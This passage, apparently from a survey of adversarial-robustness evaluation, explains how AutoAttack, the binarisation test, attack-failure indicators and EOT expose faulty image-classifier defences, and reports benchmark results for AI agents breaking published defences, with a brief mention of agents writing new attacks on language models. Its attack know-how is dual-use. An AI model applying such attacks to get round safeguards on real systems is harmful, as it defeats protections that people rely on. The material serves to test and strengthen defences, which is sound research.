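Here z_y is the raw score of the true label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 12, 8 and 2, and the first label is correct. The loss is −(12 − 8)/(12 − 2) = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.4, whereas the gradient of the cross-entropy would round to zero, as it did in defensive distillation. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target nine wrong labels in turn.

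The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so a defence can't mislead it by spoiling them. It changes randomly placed squares of pixels, reads the classifier's scores, keeps a change if it helps, and repeats this up to 5,000 times. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB did not lower the network's accuracy from 79%. The two versions of PGD lowered it to 40% and 32%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20%.

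Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 64.25% to 0%. For the one exception, the designers had run PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, and their figure differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 points.

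By the cryptographers' convention, all 48 claims failed, but many of the drops are small. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Some designers had used only part of the test set, so a drop of a fraction of a point could be sampling error. The large drops, which occurred in 13 models (about a quarter), are better evidence of faulty evaluation. Several designers did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model, so the models tested are not a random sample.

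About 70% of the improvement came from switching to a loss that Carlini and Wagner had used in 2016. Croce and Hein averaged robust accuracy over the 43 models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks. PGD with cross-entropy, momentum and a well-chosen fixed step gave 54.84%. Replacing cross-entropy with the 2016 loss, a difference of raw scores, lowered this to 50.42%. Croce and Hein's new loss and automatic step size together lowered it to 48.53%.

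### Where AutoAttack fails

The standard version of AutoAttack is designed for classifiers that always give the same answer for the same image and that software can differentiate through. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step and let Square Attack keep a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. They drop FAB because it stops so close to the boundary between labels that a slight change in the classifier can make the attack fail. With these changes, all nine randomised models they tested fell below their reported accuracy, seven by more than 10 points.

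Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, measured what happens without such changes. They ran AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, with no averaging, on defences that they also attacked by hand. Against random input transformations, both versions left 12% accuracy and the hand-made attack left none. Against k-Winners-Take-All, which isn't random but has a very jagged loss, the two versions left 35% and 28%, and the hand-made attack left 9%. Neither version could run on a defence that compresses images with JPEG. When Pintor and colleagues computed the attacks without the compression and tested the resulting images on the full defence, accuracy was 51% and 70%, compared with 1% when they used BPDA.

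Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and passing it is weak evidence that a defence is robust. DiffPure and *Ensemble everything everywhere* both did well under AutoAttack but much worse under attacks designed specifically against them.

### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, either the classifier is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, tell the two apart by running the attack on a classifier that certainly has an adversarial example. Their *binarisation test* handles one image at a time:

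1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, which turns the network's internal features into scores for the labels.
2. Make random copies of the image that lie well inside the perturbation budget, and others that lie exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to label the first group "inside" and the second group "edge". If it can't get every copy right, skip this image.
4. Run the designers' own attack on the new two-label classifier, starting from the original image.

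Every edge copy is now an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. If the attack can't find one, its failure against the original defence is not evidence that the defence is robust.

The one-pixel rounding defence from earlier shows how this test exposes masking. The original pixel has a brightness of 0.50, the budget is 0.20, and the defence rounds to the nearest tenth. Inside copies at 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58 become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and an edge copy at 0.70 becomes 0.7. The new last layer separates the edge copy from the inside copies with a boundary at 0.65. The rounding is still in place, so the gradient at the original pixel is still zero, and PGD started there never moves and scores 0. An attack with BPDA reaches 0.70 and scores 1.

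Zimmermann and colleagues also compare the attack with blind guessing, allowing about as many guesses as the attack makes queries. In the one-pixel example, a random point within the budget succeeds one time in eight, so 20 guesses succeed about 93% of the time. PGD with 20 steps succeeds far less often, which is strong evidence that something is wrong with the attack. But if guessing nearly always succeeds, the test is too easy to reveal a mediocre attack. The tester can make it harder by adding inside copies or by moving the new boundary closer to the edge copies.

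Defences with detectors need two versions of the test. In the ordinary version, the attack must find a planted image that the detector accepts. The detector may reject almost nothing in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. In the second version, the attack must therefore find a planted image that the detector rejects.

### Eleven of thirteen evaluations flagged

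Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defences with faulty evaluations. To pass, an attack had to find a planted example for 95% of the images. Eleven of the original attacks failed, including the one that the designers of thermometer encoding had used in their ICLR 2018 paper.

Two of these eleven defences had not been independently broken before, so for them the test results were predictions. For one defence, the designers' attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, because a coding error let the layers that rescale the network's internal values keep changing during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The designers of the other defence had ignored their own detector.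 An attack that took account of it cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two bad evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack but pushed each image away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the true label, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this mistake because its two-label classifier always starts out correct. In the test of the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test hard enough to prevent this.

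It is less clear how often the test would reject a good evaluation. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences also failed it. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that even stronger attacks exist in those cases, so the test may have been right. The tester also chooses the difficulty. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest setting and ease it until the attack passes, so a hopeful designer could make the test too easy. A reviewer would also need to see the score for random guessing.

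### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues monitor the attack itself, without planting anything. They argue that researchers mostly neglected the 2019 guidelines because applying them by hand is difficult, so they turned common failures into measurements that a program can make:

| Indicator | What sets it off |
| --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error |
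| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the image |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still made at least 1% of the total progress |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in used to compute the attack, but not the real defence |
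| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change |

Suppose a 50-step attack reduces the quantity it is minimising from 2.0 to 0.8 by step 40 and to 0.5 by step 50. The last ten steps contributed 0.3 of the total reduction of 1.5, or 20%. This triggers the fourth indicator, so the evaluator should run the attack for longer.

The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries had a fault known as silent success, in which it returned the last point it reached even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. A designer who used any of these libraries correctly could still have overestimated a defence's robustness.

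Each of seven flawed evaluations triggered at least one indicator. The evaluation of defensive distillation triggered the first and last. An undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered none. Pintor and colleagues then applied the remedy for each indicator and measured accuracy again on 100 images. Accuracy fell from 95% to 1% for distillation and from 75% to 3% for Deep Neural Rejection, a detector. Its lead designer, Angelo Sotgiu, is also one of the indicators' inventors.

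These results show that the indicators detect known mistakes. Pintor and colleagues chose the seven evaluations because they knew them to be wrong, and the two sound evaluations are too few to measure how often the indicators raise false alarms. They also tested six robust models from recent papers, using AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. In every case the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images, which triggered the sixth indicator, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But Croce and Hein had found one of these models only three points less robust than its designers reported, so an alarm is a reason to investigate, though the error may be small.

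RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, has since automated a similar check. According to Pintor and colleagues, it flags an evaluation if Square Attack does better than the attacks that use gradients.

### Passing the masking checklist

Checking for the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018 is easier than running any of these tests, and designers began to cite the absence of the signs as proof that a defence didn't mask gradients. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how much to add. Its designers reported that it showed none of the five signs, but according to Popovic and colleagues it still masks gradients.

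Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step (EOT), accuracy with noise fell to 44.50%, lower than without noise. In all sixteen combinations of network, budget and noise type that they tried, the noise appeared to help under ordinary PGD but lowered accuracy under PGD with EOT.

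A defence that adds mild noise can pass the checklist because the noise weakens the gradient's signal without destroying it, so attacks still succeed more often with more steps or a larger perturbation budget. A defence that does show one of the checklist's warning signs still needs an explanation. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with expectation over transformation (EOT) to the checklist, but warn that even this may miss some cases.

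### AI agents as attackers

An author could also give the finished defence to an AI system and ask it to find an attack. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures how well AI systems do this. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 more whose code was simplified for a self-study course. The system receives the code, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

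| Agent | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows date from March 2025 and the others from the conference version that July. The exercises use ideas from real defences, so the gap between the columns comes largely from the state of the code. Carlini and colleagues had the agent work in four stages: get the defence running in a usable form, make it differentiable, run FGSM, and extend that attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively, so half of its 40 failures came at the first stage and nearly three-quarters came before it had a usable gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow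 library. Some failures involved masking. In one, the agent made up a gradient for a non-differentiable step, using the sum of the image's pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples.

Human reviewers would have faced the same obstacle. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code and could get the defences from only 46 of them to run, even after spending a few hours on each failure. Authors who test a defence before submission have a working copy and know what every part does, so the 75% to 87% on clean code may be a better guide to what an agent could have done for them. The cost would have been trivial, since the March tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

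Neither column should reach 100%, because the benchmark includes some defences that use adversarial training, and the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. Attacks that break some of the other defences had already been published, and the models might have been trained on them, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much.

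Nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Those models have found new attacks on ciphers, so the 2025 scores are probably well below what an author could get from an agent today. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that wrote new attacks on language models, mostly by recombining parts of existing ones. The new attacks were stronger than more than 30 earlier attacks, and the paper proposes such runs as the minimum test for any defence.

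### Which tools existed in time

When a 2022 test exposes a flaw in a 2017 defence, the defence's designers could have caught it only if they already had the components later used to build the test.

| Check | Published | Main parts it needs | Parts available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack's versions of PGD | 2020 | PGD and a loss on raw scores | June 2017 |
| Attack without gradients | 2017 | Repeated queries to the classifier | By 2017 |
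| Zero-gradient indicator | 2021 | The gradients themselves | Before 2015 |
| Attack with no size limit | Warning sign in 2018 | Any optimisation attack | 2013 |
| EOT added to the checklist | 2022 | Averaged gradients | July 2017 |
| Binarisation test | 2022 | A linear classifier trained on the network's features | Before 2015 |
| AI agent | 2025 | A capable language model | About 2025 |

The binarisation test uses the defence designers' own attack and a classifier that any machine-learning student can train, so the designers of defensive distillation could have run it in 2015 if they had thought of it.

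A ready-made test would not have settled every case. Defense-GAN takes 0.7 seconds to rebuild a digit, so Square Attack's 5,000 queries would take about an hour per image, or four days for 100 images on one graphics card. Averaging over Defense-GAN's random starting codes would add to that time, and its planted examples might not survive a second projection. Defense-VAE takes nine milliseconds, so the same search would take 45 seconds per image, and ordinary PGD should be quicker.

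Timing is less of an excuse for later defences. AutoAttack appeared in March 2020, too late for k-Winners-Take-All to use before acceptance, but attacks that only query the classifier were already available. By the time IEEE S&P accepted Sabre for 2024, anyone could download AutoAttack, the indicators and the binarisation test. Sabre would probably have triggered the sixth indicator, because it reported an impossibly high accuracy at a very large perturbation budget.
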